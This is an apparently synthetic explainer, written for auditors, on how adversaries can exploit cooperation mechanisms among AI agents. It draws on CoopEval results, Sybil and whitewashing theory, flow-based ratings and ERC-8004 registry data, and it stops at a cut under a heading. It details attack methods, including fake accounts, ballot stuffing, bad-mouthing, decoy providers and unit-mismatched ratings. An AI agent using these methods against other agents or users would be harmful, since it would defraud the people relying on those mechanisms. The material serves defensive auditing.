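# How adversaries can game mechanisms built to foster cooperation among AI agents

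## The five mechanisms, the adversary and the measures of failure

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions. Many now deal with other users' agents to buy services, share computing resources, divide up work and negotiate prices. Most newer agents are LLM agents, which use a large language model to decide and act. Each agent serves its own user, so two agents that would both gain by cooperating may each still have a reason to cheat. Designers have several mechanisms for removing that reason: reputation systems, reward sharing, commitment devices, mediators and opponent shaping. An adversary is a participant who plans its actions around a mechanism's rules to take value from others or harm them. An auditor wants to know how much an adversary could take, what resources the attack would require, and who would bear the loss.

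### The social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents agree to trade, and each then decides whether to deliver its goods (cooperate) or keep them (defect), without seeing the other's choice. Their earnings are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
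| **A cooperates** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A defects** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice, so two agents that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can earn more by changing its own strategy alone. A lone defector gains 2 compared with cooperating, while its victim loses 3, so their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.

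### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

A reputation system attaches a record to each agent, which others use to decide whether to deal with it. The record is often summarized as a reputation score, a number computed from past conduct or feedback. Defecting earns an agent 2 more than cooperating in the current round. If every later partner sees the record and defects in return, the defector earns 1 instead of 3 in each later round, a loss of 2 per round. The losses cancel the gain if the agent can expect at least one later round on average, which is the case when the chance of another round is at least one half. This calculation holds only if records are true and identities are stable. An agent that can drop its record and come back under a new name avoids the later losses.

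Reward sharing covers any rule or habit by which agents pass on, pool or divide what they earn. Suppose each agent hands half of its earnings to the other. Mutual cooperation still yields 3 each, but a lone defector now keeps only 2.5 of its 5, and its victim receives the other 2.5. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, as it is in this game for any share above 40%. The weakness is that agents can underreport their earnings. A defector that earns 5 and declares 1 hands over 0.5 and keeps 4.5, which is more than the 3 it would get from honest cooperation.

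A commitment device lets an agent bind its future actions so that others can rely on them. Examples include contracts and published code that the agent cannot later change. If both agents sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its victim 3, defecting against a cooperator brings 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating against a defector brings 3 instead of 0. An agent that instead binds itself to cooperate unconditionally becomes a safe target, because the other agent still earns 5 by defecting. The contract must also be binding, since a defector that can close its account before the 3 is due keeps the full 5.

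A mediator is a third party that acts for those who delegate to it, under rules known in advance. A suitable rule for the trade above is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns 3. An agent that defects directly against one that has delegated earns 1, because the mediator defects back. Delegating never earns less than defecting directly, and it earns more whenever the other agent delegates. The agents must trust the mediator to follow its published rule and favour nobody, but they don't have to trust each other.

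Opponent shaping means acting so as to steer how another agent learns. A single agent can do it without a platform or institution. The usual target is a naive learner, an agent that improves its own reward while treating the others as a fixed part of the environment. A shaper might repay cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Over many rounds, the learner finds that cooperating earns about 3 a round, while defecting earns about 1 after a good first round, and its behaviour drifts towards cooperation. This works only if the co-player learns from these rounds. A program fixed to defect will go on defecting whatever the shaper does. Nothing in the technique limits it to outcomes that are good for the learner.

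### What the mechanisms achieve when nobody attacks

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism on the same games with the same models: repetition, where the same agents meet again and again; reputation, where partners change each round but can see records; mediation; and contracts that move payments between players depending on what they do. Such contracts are both a commitment device and a form of reward sharing. The study did not test opponent shaping or standing rules for pooling income.

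The agents played four social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs differ slightly from those above, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each has reason to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half and is then split evenly among all three, whether or not they paid in.

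The experiments used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. These date from 2024 and 2025, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and hid the names of the games. They ran every match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions in all. Under repetition and reputation, the models saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under mediation and contracts, each participating agent first proposed a design, then the group held an approval vote and played under the winning design.

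The table gives average earnings across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what each player earns if all defect and 1 is what each earns if all cooperate. For the right-hand column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps of selection, in which models that earned more took up a growing share of the population. They could not apply this method to the reputation mechanism.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
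|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record and its earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The spread is surprising because the mechanisms are nearly equal in theory. The same paper proves that if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each of the four kinds of mechanism can sustain that outcome among rational players. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds, and the full result for reputation also needs the longer kind of record. But everyone defecting throughout remains an equilibrium under all four, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a blog post on the work, Tewolde suggests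 that legibility may explain part of the difference, since a contract states the new payoffs outright while agents have to interpret a history of past rounds. Tewolde also warns that the ranking compares particular implementations, one or two per family, so a better-designed reputation system might well score above 0.32.

Three of the results matter to an auditor even though no one was attacking. In the first, under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. This preference for blank records encourages whitewashing, the practice of dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

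The agents' proposed designs were often faulty, too. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 11% to 20% of the proposed mediators gave agents a reason not to delegate even when everyone else did. The rate was higher in the other two games.

Some individual results were bad even though the average was good. In the public goods game under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. The uncertainty on both figures is large. Still, Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and an adversary could try to exploit a mechanism that lets one agent gain from another's generosity.

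None of the scores measures resistance to attack. The experimenters' software kept identities fixed and records true, enforced every contract and ran every mediator as designed, so the mechanisms' assumptions were guaranteed to hold. The selection step puts pressure on the population, but it only changes the mix of six models that all play within the rules. Tewolde describes tests against deceptive and exploitative adversaries as ongoing work. The scores are best read as showing what a mechanism can deliver while its assumptions hold, whereas an audit examines what remains when someone tries to break them.

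### Describing the adversary

In security engineering, a threat model is a written description of the attacker. Without one, the claim that a mechanism is safe is meaningless because it doesn't specify which attackers the mechanism is safe from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing frameworks describe attackers by identity, intent, motivation, capability and opportunity. For systems of many agents, it proposes adding characteristics such as the attacker's position in the network and how far its influence spreads. An auditor of a cooperation mechanism can cover most of these characteristics by recording the adversary's aim, identities, money, knowledge of the rules, ability to learn and accomplices.

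The adversary's aim comes first because it determines which deterrents can work. An adversary seeking profit stops once the attack costs more than it brings in. One that wants to do damage, such as a competitor of the victim, will accept a loss. The contract described earlier, with its payment of 3, deters a profit-seeker, who would end up with 2 instead of 3, but not a rival who expects to gain 10 in another market if the trade falls through.

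The number of identities an adversary can use depends heavily on where the mechanism runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all the agents can count them. In an open environment, the auditor should assume that one party can appear as many, which is the basis of a Sybil attack, unless each identity is hard to obtain.

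Money means the budget for fees, deposits and bait. An adversary with a large budget can trade honestly for months to build a good score, then exploit it to commit fraud in a single big sale. A description that lists only the cost of the final fraud omits the cost of building the score.

It is safer to assume that the adversary knows all the rules. Contracts and mediators depend on participants knowing the terms, so those terms can hardly be kept secret. A platform may be able to hide how it detects fraud, but an adversary that can learn will probe for the thresholds. The description of the adversary should state separately whether it can learn, because an attacker that varies its approach and keeps whatever works is far harder to withstand than a script that repeats one trick.

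Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that computer security usually assumes the worst case, in which all compromised machines collude under a single controller. They suggest that this assumption may apply to agents as well, and it is a sensible default for cooperation mechanisms. Two colluding agents can praise each other, sign contracts with each other that they never mean to test, and vote for the same mediator. Checks on each agent separately may find nothing wrong.

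*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of ERC-8004, gives a real example of such a description. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and related blockchains. AI agents list themselves in these registries and receive ratings. The study's adversary controls an unlimited number of accounts, each of which costs only a network fee to create and fund. It can rate an agent without paying a deposit, registering or ever having dealt with that agent. The only restriction the registry enforces is that an agent's registered owner or operator may not rate it. These assumptions are severe but realistic, because they follow from the registry's actual rules. The study can leave out accomplices because an adversary with unlimited accounts hardly needs them.

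An adversary differs from a free-rider, which takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing but does not otherwise attack the mechanism. In the three-player public goods game, when two players contribute and one free-rides, the contributors earn 1 each and the free-rider earns 2. If all three contributed, each would earn 1.5. Any penalty above 0.5 for free-riding therefore makes contributing the better choice, and a free-rider that cares about its earnings will contribute. An adversary instead looks for ways to get others penalized. If complaints trigger the penalty, it can file a few false ones against a competitor.

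Researchers who study fault-tolerant computer systems make a related distinction. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) sorts agents into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Byzantine agents may depart from the protocol in any way, from simple malfunction to organised collusion. Altruistic agents always follow it. Rational agents, including free-riders, depart from it when that raises their payoff in the game. An adversary that wants to cause damage counts as Byzantine. One that wants profit is harder to classify, since it also maximises a payoff but does so with moves that the designers left out of the game, such as opening a second account. Honest agents, which use the mechanism as its designers intended, may be altruistic or rational. For example, a self-interested trader that keeps its contracts because breach is expensive is honest and rational.

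*SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models of cryptocurrency security, reports that analysts who sort players into the three types usually calculate a rational player's expected earnings under the worst arrangement of Byzantine players and the worst strategies those players could choose. An auditor can test a cooperation mechanism in the same way, by checking whether self-interested agents still have a reason to cooperate when the adversary does its worst. If they don't, the adversary need not defeat every participant, because the others will stop cooperating on their own.

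### Four measures of failure

The simplest measure is the gain from the best deviation, which is the most an agent could earn by changing its behaviour while everyone else's stays the same, minus what it earns now. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, gives the formal version. For player i, the gain is u(best response of i, others as they are) − u(everyone as they are), where u is player i's earnings. The sum over all players is called NashConv, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If two agents both cooperate in the trade above with no mechanism in place, each could earn 5 instead of 3 by deviating, so the gain is 2 for each and NashConv is 4. With the contract and its payment of 3 in place, the best deviation earns only 2, so each agent does better by continuing to cooperate and the gain falls to zero.

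That zero depends on which moves the calculation allows. Suppose an agent can abandon its account instead of paying the 3, and a fresh account costs 0.5. Defecting and disappearing now brings 4.5, and the gain is 1.5. The allowed moves are therefore the first thing to check in somebody else's calculation. Most real mechanisms allow too many moves for anyone to compute the best response exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the usual alternative, which is to hold all the other agents fixed and train one agent to earn as much as it can, as in an ordinary single-agent learning task. The result is a lower bound on the largest possible gain. If the trained attacker finds a gain of 1.5, the mechanism is exploitable, but an attacker that finds nothing may just be a poor one. The measure also considers only one deviator at a time, so it misses attacks that are profitable only when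 several accounts act together, and it counts what the deviator gains, not what the others lose.

Honest agents' earnings under attack account for the losses, provided they are compared with the right alternative. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) test mechanisms against hostile LLM agents in a simulated marketplace. They call a mechanism robust if honest agents' total earnings stay positive under the strongest optimised attack, relative to having no mechanism under the same attack. Earnings can stay positive and still be lower than they would be without the mechanism. For example, a reputation system might persuade honest agents to cooperate with anyone who has a good score, when adversaries, who always defect, have all bought good scores. An honest agent then earns 3 in a round with an honest partner and 0 in a round with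 an adversary. Without the system, everybody would defect and earn 1. If one partner in five is an adversary, the honest agent averages 2.4 a round. The attack lowers its earnings by 0.6, but it still does much better than it would without the system. If seven partners in ten are adversaries, the average falls to 0.9, which is positive but less than the 1 it would earn without the system. The system begins to do harm once adversaries make up more than two thirds of partners.

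An auditor needs three figures: earnings with the mechanism and no attack, earnings with the mechanism under attack, and earnings under the same attack without the mechanism. Without the third figure, the auditor can tell how much the attack reduced earnings but not whether the mechanism helped.

The breakdown point, a measure from statistics, is the share of inputs an attacker must control to move a score to any value it likes. Suppose an agent has ten ratings of 90, and the system averages ratings without limiting their size. One more rating of −900 brings the average to 0. A single rating, if extreme enough, can do this however many honest ratings there are, so the average has a breakdown point of zero. The median, the middle value when the ratings are put in order, would have stayed at 90. An attacker must supply about as many ratings as all the honest reviewers together to control the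 median, so its breakdown point is 50%. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* applies this comparison to ERC-8004, whose built-in summary function returns an average.

A high breakdown point offers less protection when identities are cheap, because it measures how many inputs an attacker needs but not what they cost. Controlling half of the ratings is hard if each must come from a verified customer. If accounts are nearly free, the attacker in the example needs only eleven of them to outnumber the ten honest ratings.

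To measure attack cost against value at stake, the auditor compares what the adversary must spend to carry out the attack once with what the adversary can take. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* made this comparison for Base, one of the blockchains that carry the registry. It set the threshold of trust at a score of 90 and found that a single rating, costing $0.0027 in fees, would lift the median agent over it. The median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much. Past payments are only a stand-in for what a thief could take, since an attacker cares about future deals, but a ratio this large leaves plenty of room for error.

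In harder cases, the result depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a false reputation costs 5 to build and lets the adversary cheat each buyer out of 3. With a single buyer, the attack loses 2. But the same false score works on every buyer who sees it, so if forty of them deal with the adversary before the first complaint registers, it takes 120 for the same 5. The value at stake therefore has to include everything the adversary can take before the mechanism reacts. If the adversary wants to do damage, the auditor compares the attack's cost with the adversary's budget and counts the harm to the victims instead of the adversary's gains.

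*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments in open markets of AI agents, points out that a buyer that bases its decision to pay directly on a reputation score may put any amount at risk, because the score doesn't limit the payment. Raising the cost of an attack from a fraction of a cent to $100 does not protect such a buyer from a seller asking for $1,000. The buyer also needs to limit how much it will pay a seller with a given score.

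## Checking what a new identity costs

A reputation system records what each participant did, and a vote on a mediator's design counts participants. Neither works if anyone can open another account for free, so an audit should check what a new identity costs before it examines anything else. An adversary with free accounts can also escape a contract by abandoning the account that owes the money, or claim several shares of a divided reward under false names. Even opponent shaping depends on identity, since an agent that responds to defection by defecting has to recognise the defector when it returns.

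An adversary can use its extra identities all at once, in a Sybil attack, or one after another, in whitewashing.

### Why an open system cannot count its members

The basic result on Sybil attacks comes from Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, *The Sybil Attack*. These networks keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it, but the copies give no protection if one party secretly runs all the machines. Douceur asked how a computer that knows the others only through their messages could tell that two of them are really different.

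If no authority vouches for identities, the only direct test is to set each one a task that a single machine could not do twice at once, such as storing a large amount of data or solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits. They must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 1,000 times that member's resources can pass as 1,000 members. They must also test everyone at the same time, or an attacker can pass once and then reuse the same machine to pass under another name.

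Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If any ten accepted identities can admit a new one, an attacker that gets ten identities through the test can then admit as many more as it likes. And if 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times, a single weak machine can enter 100 times by satisfying a different ten members each time.

Douceur concluded that a large open system needs an authority that vouches for identities, though the authority may be hard to see. One storage network of the time identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. Douceur warned that a planned privacy feature, which would let machines vary their addresses, would undermine the network's security even if the network itself didn't change. An auditor should find out who vouches for identities in the system under review. It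 may be a payment company or a telephone operator that doesn't know the system depends on it.

### The price of a fresh start

In the trade from the previous section, a cheat gains 2 by defecting. To deter whitewashing, returning under a new name must lose the cheat at least that much. Suppose that every newcomer must cooperate in its first round while its established partner defects. The newcomer earns 0 instead of 3, so a returning cheat loses 3 in the next round. If it values the next round's earnings at a fraction d of this round's, it gains nothing overall by cheating when 3d is at least 2. The rule works on agents that discount the next round's earnings by no more than a third, counting any chance that there will be no next round as part of the discount. Honest newcomers lose the same 3, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

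Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that when names are free, no arrangement does much better than penalizing newcomers in this way. In their model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but players can change names at will. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Players also make occasional mistakes.

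In Friedman and Resnick's "paying your dues" strategy, newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans defect against newcomers just often enough to make taking a new name unattractive. With a turnover rate α of 0.1, veterans defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 if nobody could change names. The loss is small in this example, but it falls entirely on newcomers and grows with turnover.

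In theory, a population can sustain full cooperation without putting newcomers at a disadvantage if every agent follows the rule of defecting forever once anyone has defected. But under this rule, a single mistake or malicious player ends cooperation for the whole population. A designer who tests only with well-behaved agents could therefore wrongly conclude that newcomers need not face any disadvantage.

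The form of the dues also affects how much is lost overall. When a veteran takes advantage of a newcomer in the trade above, their joint earnings fall only from 6 to 5, because most of the newcomer's loss goes to the veteran. If newcomers and their partners instead both defect for two rounds, this deters cheats about as well, but each pair earns 2 instead of 6 in each round, so the total loss is 8 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick likewise conclude that schemes that start newcomers on low stakes are less efficient than schemes that pass the newcomers' losses to veterans.

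All these calculations assume that a cheat can gain at most 2. If an established agent can win a contract worth 200 and disappear, dues of 3 are negligible. The auditor should therefore compare the dues with the full value at stake.

A quick check is to compare a blank record with a bad one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes an older system, Sporas, that starts newcomers at the minimum reputation, so nobody can improve a score by starting again. The auditor should also check how agents treat blank records in practice, since the models in the CoopEval experiments favored them.

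### Scores that fake identities cannot raise

Dues discourage an agent from returning under a new identity, but they do little against an adversary that pays them for each of fifty accounts and has the accounts praise one another. A large class of reputation scores is vulnerable to this. These scores are symmetric, meaning that they depend only on the pattern of ratings, so swapping the agents' names would simply swap their scores. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links, is an example. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof in rank. That is, none can always prevent an agent from raising its rank by creating fake accounts, unless it gives everyone the same score and is therefore useless.

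*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof. Suppose there are four agents, and agent 4 ranks above agent 1. Agent 1 creates fake copies of agents 2, 3 and 4. The copies rate one another and agent 1 exactly as the originals do, and agent 1 rates the copies as it rates the originals. The network now has two identical halves joined at agent 1. The fake agent 4 has the same position as the real one, so a symmetric score must treat them equally. Agent 1 now controls an identity that ranks level with the real agent 4, which ranked above agent 1 before the copies were made.

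Copying a whole market takes many accounts, so the attack is less practical when identities are expensive. But *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score is Sybil-proof in rank even if the attacker can add only one identity. Limiting each person to two accounts therefore doesn't guarantee that such a score is Sybil-proof in rank.

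The theorem does not apply to scores that are calculated from a particular agent the user trusts, often the user itself. One method treats each link of trust as a pipe with a fixed capacity. An agent's score is the maximum flow, the most that could run through the pipes from the starting point to that agent. Even if an adversary copies the whole network, the flow still begins at the original starting point and not at the copy.

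Suppose a single link of capacity 2 connects the honest part of the network to an adversary's accounts. The accounts can vouch for each other in any amount, but no more than 2 can reach any of them from the starting point. Each fake identity therefore scores at most 2, however many the adversary creates.

The limit applies to each identity separately. If the user is willing to risk 2 on every seller with a score of 2, a hundred fake sellers could take 200 in total, unless each loss also uses up some of the link's capacity. Loiseau notes that maximum flow stops an agent from raising its own score with fake identities but does not fully protect the ranking. Tang points out that an agent can also overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score, which may be possible under maximum flow if trust in the rival flows through that agent. PathRank, a method based on the shortest path from the starting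 point, protects both score and rank against fake identities.

### Flow-based ratings on real agent payments

Post, Shah and Mislove built Bazaar, a system that used maximum flow over past sales to judge traders in online marketplaces. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, adapted the idea to AI agents that buy services from one another. They collected 66,073,201 payments made over 157 days through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of requesting it. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

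The starting point is the buyer that wants a rating. Trust runs from this buyer to the providers it already pays, then to other buyers that pay the same providers, and finally to the new providers those buyers use. Each link's capacity is the amount of money paid. Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4. A second buyer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to score the new provider:

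- The flow rating is 4, because everything has to pass through the first buyer's $4 link.
- The summation rating gives each of the other buyers its own copy of the $4 link. The second buyer contributes 4 and the third contributes 1, for a score of 5.
- The amplified rating pools the two copies into a capacity of 8, which the second buyer can use in full, for a score of 8.

Ramji and colleagues compared these ratings with collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers bought. Here it scores a new provider by counting the buyers who pay it and also share another provider with the user. To test accuracy, the researchers took 90 days of payments and checked how often each method's top-ranked new provider was the one a buyer went on to use. They could do this for 813 buyers. To test security, they added a fake provider and let a simulated adversary create unlimited fake buyers.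 They then calculated the least the adversary would have to spend to get the provider to a given rank, assuming a fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

| Method | Correct provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
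| Summation rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

The amplified rating is nearly as accurate as collaborative filtering, but reaching first place by manipulation costs 23 times as much. Collaborative filtering counts a fake buyer in full after it makes a tiny payment to a provider that the victim uses, while the Anduin ratings count it only up to the amount it has paid such providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that an adversary's score cannot exceed its total spending at honest providers, no matter how many identities it has.

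Whether a cost of $8,259 deters an adversary depends on how much it can take. The 813 buyers spent $41,331 in the 90 days, so the attack costs 20% of their spending. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and first place on its list costs 2.3% of that. An adversary that diverted a small part of that buyer's future spending would make a profit. The attack costs less if the adversary can use the services it buys from honest providers.

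The proof also assumes that the victim has never paid a provider the adversary controls, and that no honest buyer has paid the provider being promoted. A patient adversary can break the first assumption by running a decoy provider that sells something useful. Suppose the victim has paid the decoy $1. Fake buyers can now pay the decoy instead of an honest provider, so the money stays with the adversary. Under the summation and amplified formulas, each fake buyer adds up to $1 to the promoted provider's score for two fees, or 3.4 cents. The flow rating, though the least accurate of the three, is the safest against this attack because the decoy can never contribute more than the $1 the victim paid it.

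The results also describe unusually active buyers. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. A buyer with no history gets no ratings, and a new provider has no rating until a buyer linked to the user has paid it. If several agents share a wallet, their histories merge.

### What counts as one AI agent

Older work on identity assumes that there is a person or machine behind each name and focuses on whether the names match. With AI agents, it is less clear what a name should refer to. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that agents can be copied, branched into separate versions and fine-tuned (trained further to change their behaviour).

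If each copy of an agent inherits its good record, an adversary can build one reputation and use it to cheat many partners at once. If the copies share a single record, the partners of every copy can see a complaint against any one of them, but only after the complaint appears. The mechanism must therefore also limit the total that all copies can have at risk at any moment.

An owner can also change an agent's model or instructions while keeping its name. The owner might earn a good record with a careful, expensive model and then switch to a cheap one, or instruct the agent to cheat. Resetting the record after every change would prevent this, but honest owners would have to pay for resets too. At dues of 3 per reset, the owner of an agent updated monthly would pay 36 a year, which is a reason to delay security fixes. A compromise is to keep the record but show the date of each change and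 lower the agent's limits for a while afterwards.

An agent that buys an established name gets a record it didn't earn. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, which finds that trade in names makes a good reputation less informative, since less skilled sellers can buy one. The work also finds that the prospect of selling a good name gives an agent that is about to leave the market a reason to behave well to the end. If identities can be transferred, the auditor should treat the market price of a good name as an upper limit on the cost of acquiring one.

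Reputation also deters cheating only if whoever decides whether to cheat cares what happens to the name. Perrault and Wilder argue that repeated dealings may support less cooperation if an agent does not care about the reputation of its future continuations. In the whitewashing sum, such an agent would discount the next round by far more than a third, so the dues would not deter it. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often it applies. They do report that changing how a task is framed, or the role suggested to a model, can dramatically change how current models behave. A record earned under one set of instructions may therefore be poor evidence of conduct under another.

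Attaching the record and penalties to the agent's owner avoids much of this difficulty. The owner chooses the model and writes the instructions, and loses money or standing if the agent cheats, whatever the agent values. This works only if new owners are harder to create than new agents.

### Who pays for each remedy

Each way of making identities costly burdens some honest participants.

| Remedy | What another identity costs an adversary | Whom it keeps out or burdens | What else it requires |
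|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The fee, every time | Agents with little business or a short stay | Very little |
| Deposit | The deposit, if someone establishes misconduct | Agents short of capital | A judge, and protection against false complaints |
| Verified owner | The price of using someone else's identity | People without accepted documents or with a need for anonymity | A trusted verifier |
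| Newcomer limits | Time and forgone profit | Every honest newcomer | Some cost for each identity |
| Flow-based score | Real spending at providers the victim uses | Newcomers without connections | A reliable record of past dealings |

Entry fees are simple, but one fee rarely suits everybody. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten rounds on average and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Cheating and returning under a new name gains a player 1. The fee must be about 100 to outweigh that gain for a rich player, but a poor player expects to earn only about 10 during its stay, so any fee that deters the rich shuts out the poor. The problem is acute in markets like the one Ramji and colleagues studied, where a $1 fee equals the price of a hundred typical purchases.

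Deposits cost honest agents less because they get the money back. At 5% annual interest, locking up $10 for a week costs about one cent. A deposit also protects against Sybil attacks if the platform limits the total value of each identity's open deals to the amount deposited. A thousand fake identities can then take no more than they forfeit. But someone has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, and an adversary might try to make a competitor lose its deposit by filing false complaints.

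Verifying owners makes it hard for one party to appear as many, as long as the rules count owners instead of accounts. It doesn't test the quality of an owner's agents, and it can expose people with good reasons for anonymity. To protect them, Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted issuer check who someone is and certify a single pseudonym for that person in each setting, using encryption that hides the pseudonym from the issuer. The holder stays anonymous but cannot start again under a second certified pseudonym in the same setting. The issuer could still guess who holds a pseudonym by watching which new one appears just after a request, so holders should wait a random time before using theirs.

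A platform can limit what newcomers do without requiring documents or capital from them. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking system for AI agents in which reports from new identities carry little weight at first and more as time passes. Owners can speed this up with a deposit or stronger verification. The system also gives newcomers a starting rank above zero so that buyers can find them. This helps honest newcomers, but if a penalised agent can fall below the starting rank, it will do better to register again. Prost adds that rate limits work only if identities cost something. If each new account is limited to five deals a day, an adversary that opens 200 free accounts can still make 1,000 deals a day.

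## Checking how a reputation score can be moved

Making identities expensive limits how many accounts an adversary can use, but one account may be enough to move a badly designed score. After checking what an identity costs, the auditor should examine the ratings and how they are combined into a score. This means checking whether the ratings measure the same thing, how far a few of them can move the score, whether each one comes from a real transaction, and whether an attack costs more than it earns.

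ERC-8004, the registry of AI agents described earlier, is a useful test case because all its ratings are public. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every rating posted on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. This produced about 155,000 ratings of some 34,000 agents.

### How the registry records a rating

A rating consists of the agent's registration number, the reviewer's account, a value, and up to two free-text tags that label what the value measures. Reviewers can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the documentation of a company that calculates its own scores from these records, explains that the registry takes the reviewer's account from the transaction itself. So nobody can post a rating from someone else's account without stealing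 its key. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but the original stays visible. They can also rate the same agent as often as they like, and one account on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

The registry stores no overall score, and whoever calls its summary function chooses which reviewers and which tags to average.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard limited scores to the range 0 to 100 and accepted a rating only if the agent had signed a permission for that reviewer. One participant in its forum discussion proposed dropping the permission, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping fake accounts. The version now in use has neither restriction.

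The objection is right about ballot stuffing (false praise used to raise a score), because an adversary can sign permissions for its own fake customers. But the permission did hinder bad-mouthing (false complaints used to lower a competitor's score). Strangers could not complain about an agent that had never given them permission, and now they can.

### Whether the ratings measure the same thing

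An average is meaningful only if its inputs share the same scale. The examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, written for developers who use the registry, include a response time of 560 milliseconds, revenues of $560 and an uptime of 99.77%. An agent with one record of each kind would average about 407. If its response time slowed to 1,160 milliseconds, its average would rise to about 607.

Such values occur in practice. On Base, 764 records exceed 100, and 730 of those report revenues. Averaging only the records with a given tag removes some of the confusion, but reviewers also use the same tag in different ways. Ethereum has 19 records tagged "review". Their median is 4, yet a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers mark out of 5 and others out of 100. An adversary can lower a competitor's average without saying anything false by giving it 5 out of 5 under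 a tag that most reviewers score out of 100.

Another check is to compare the scores of agents rated on more than one blockchain. If the ratings measured a lasting quality, an agent that scored well on one chain would tend to score well on another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the rank correlation between their two scores was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

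QuickNode counts only values from 0 to 100 whose tags are on an approved list. This filter removes the revenue figures, but a rating of 5 out of 5 still counts as 5 out of 100 if its tag is approved. The study recommends a stricter remedy, in which a public list gives each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction (whether higher is better), and the registry rejects any value outside the range.

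### How far a few ratings can move the score

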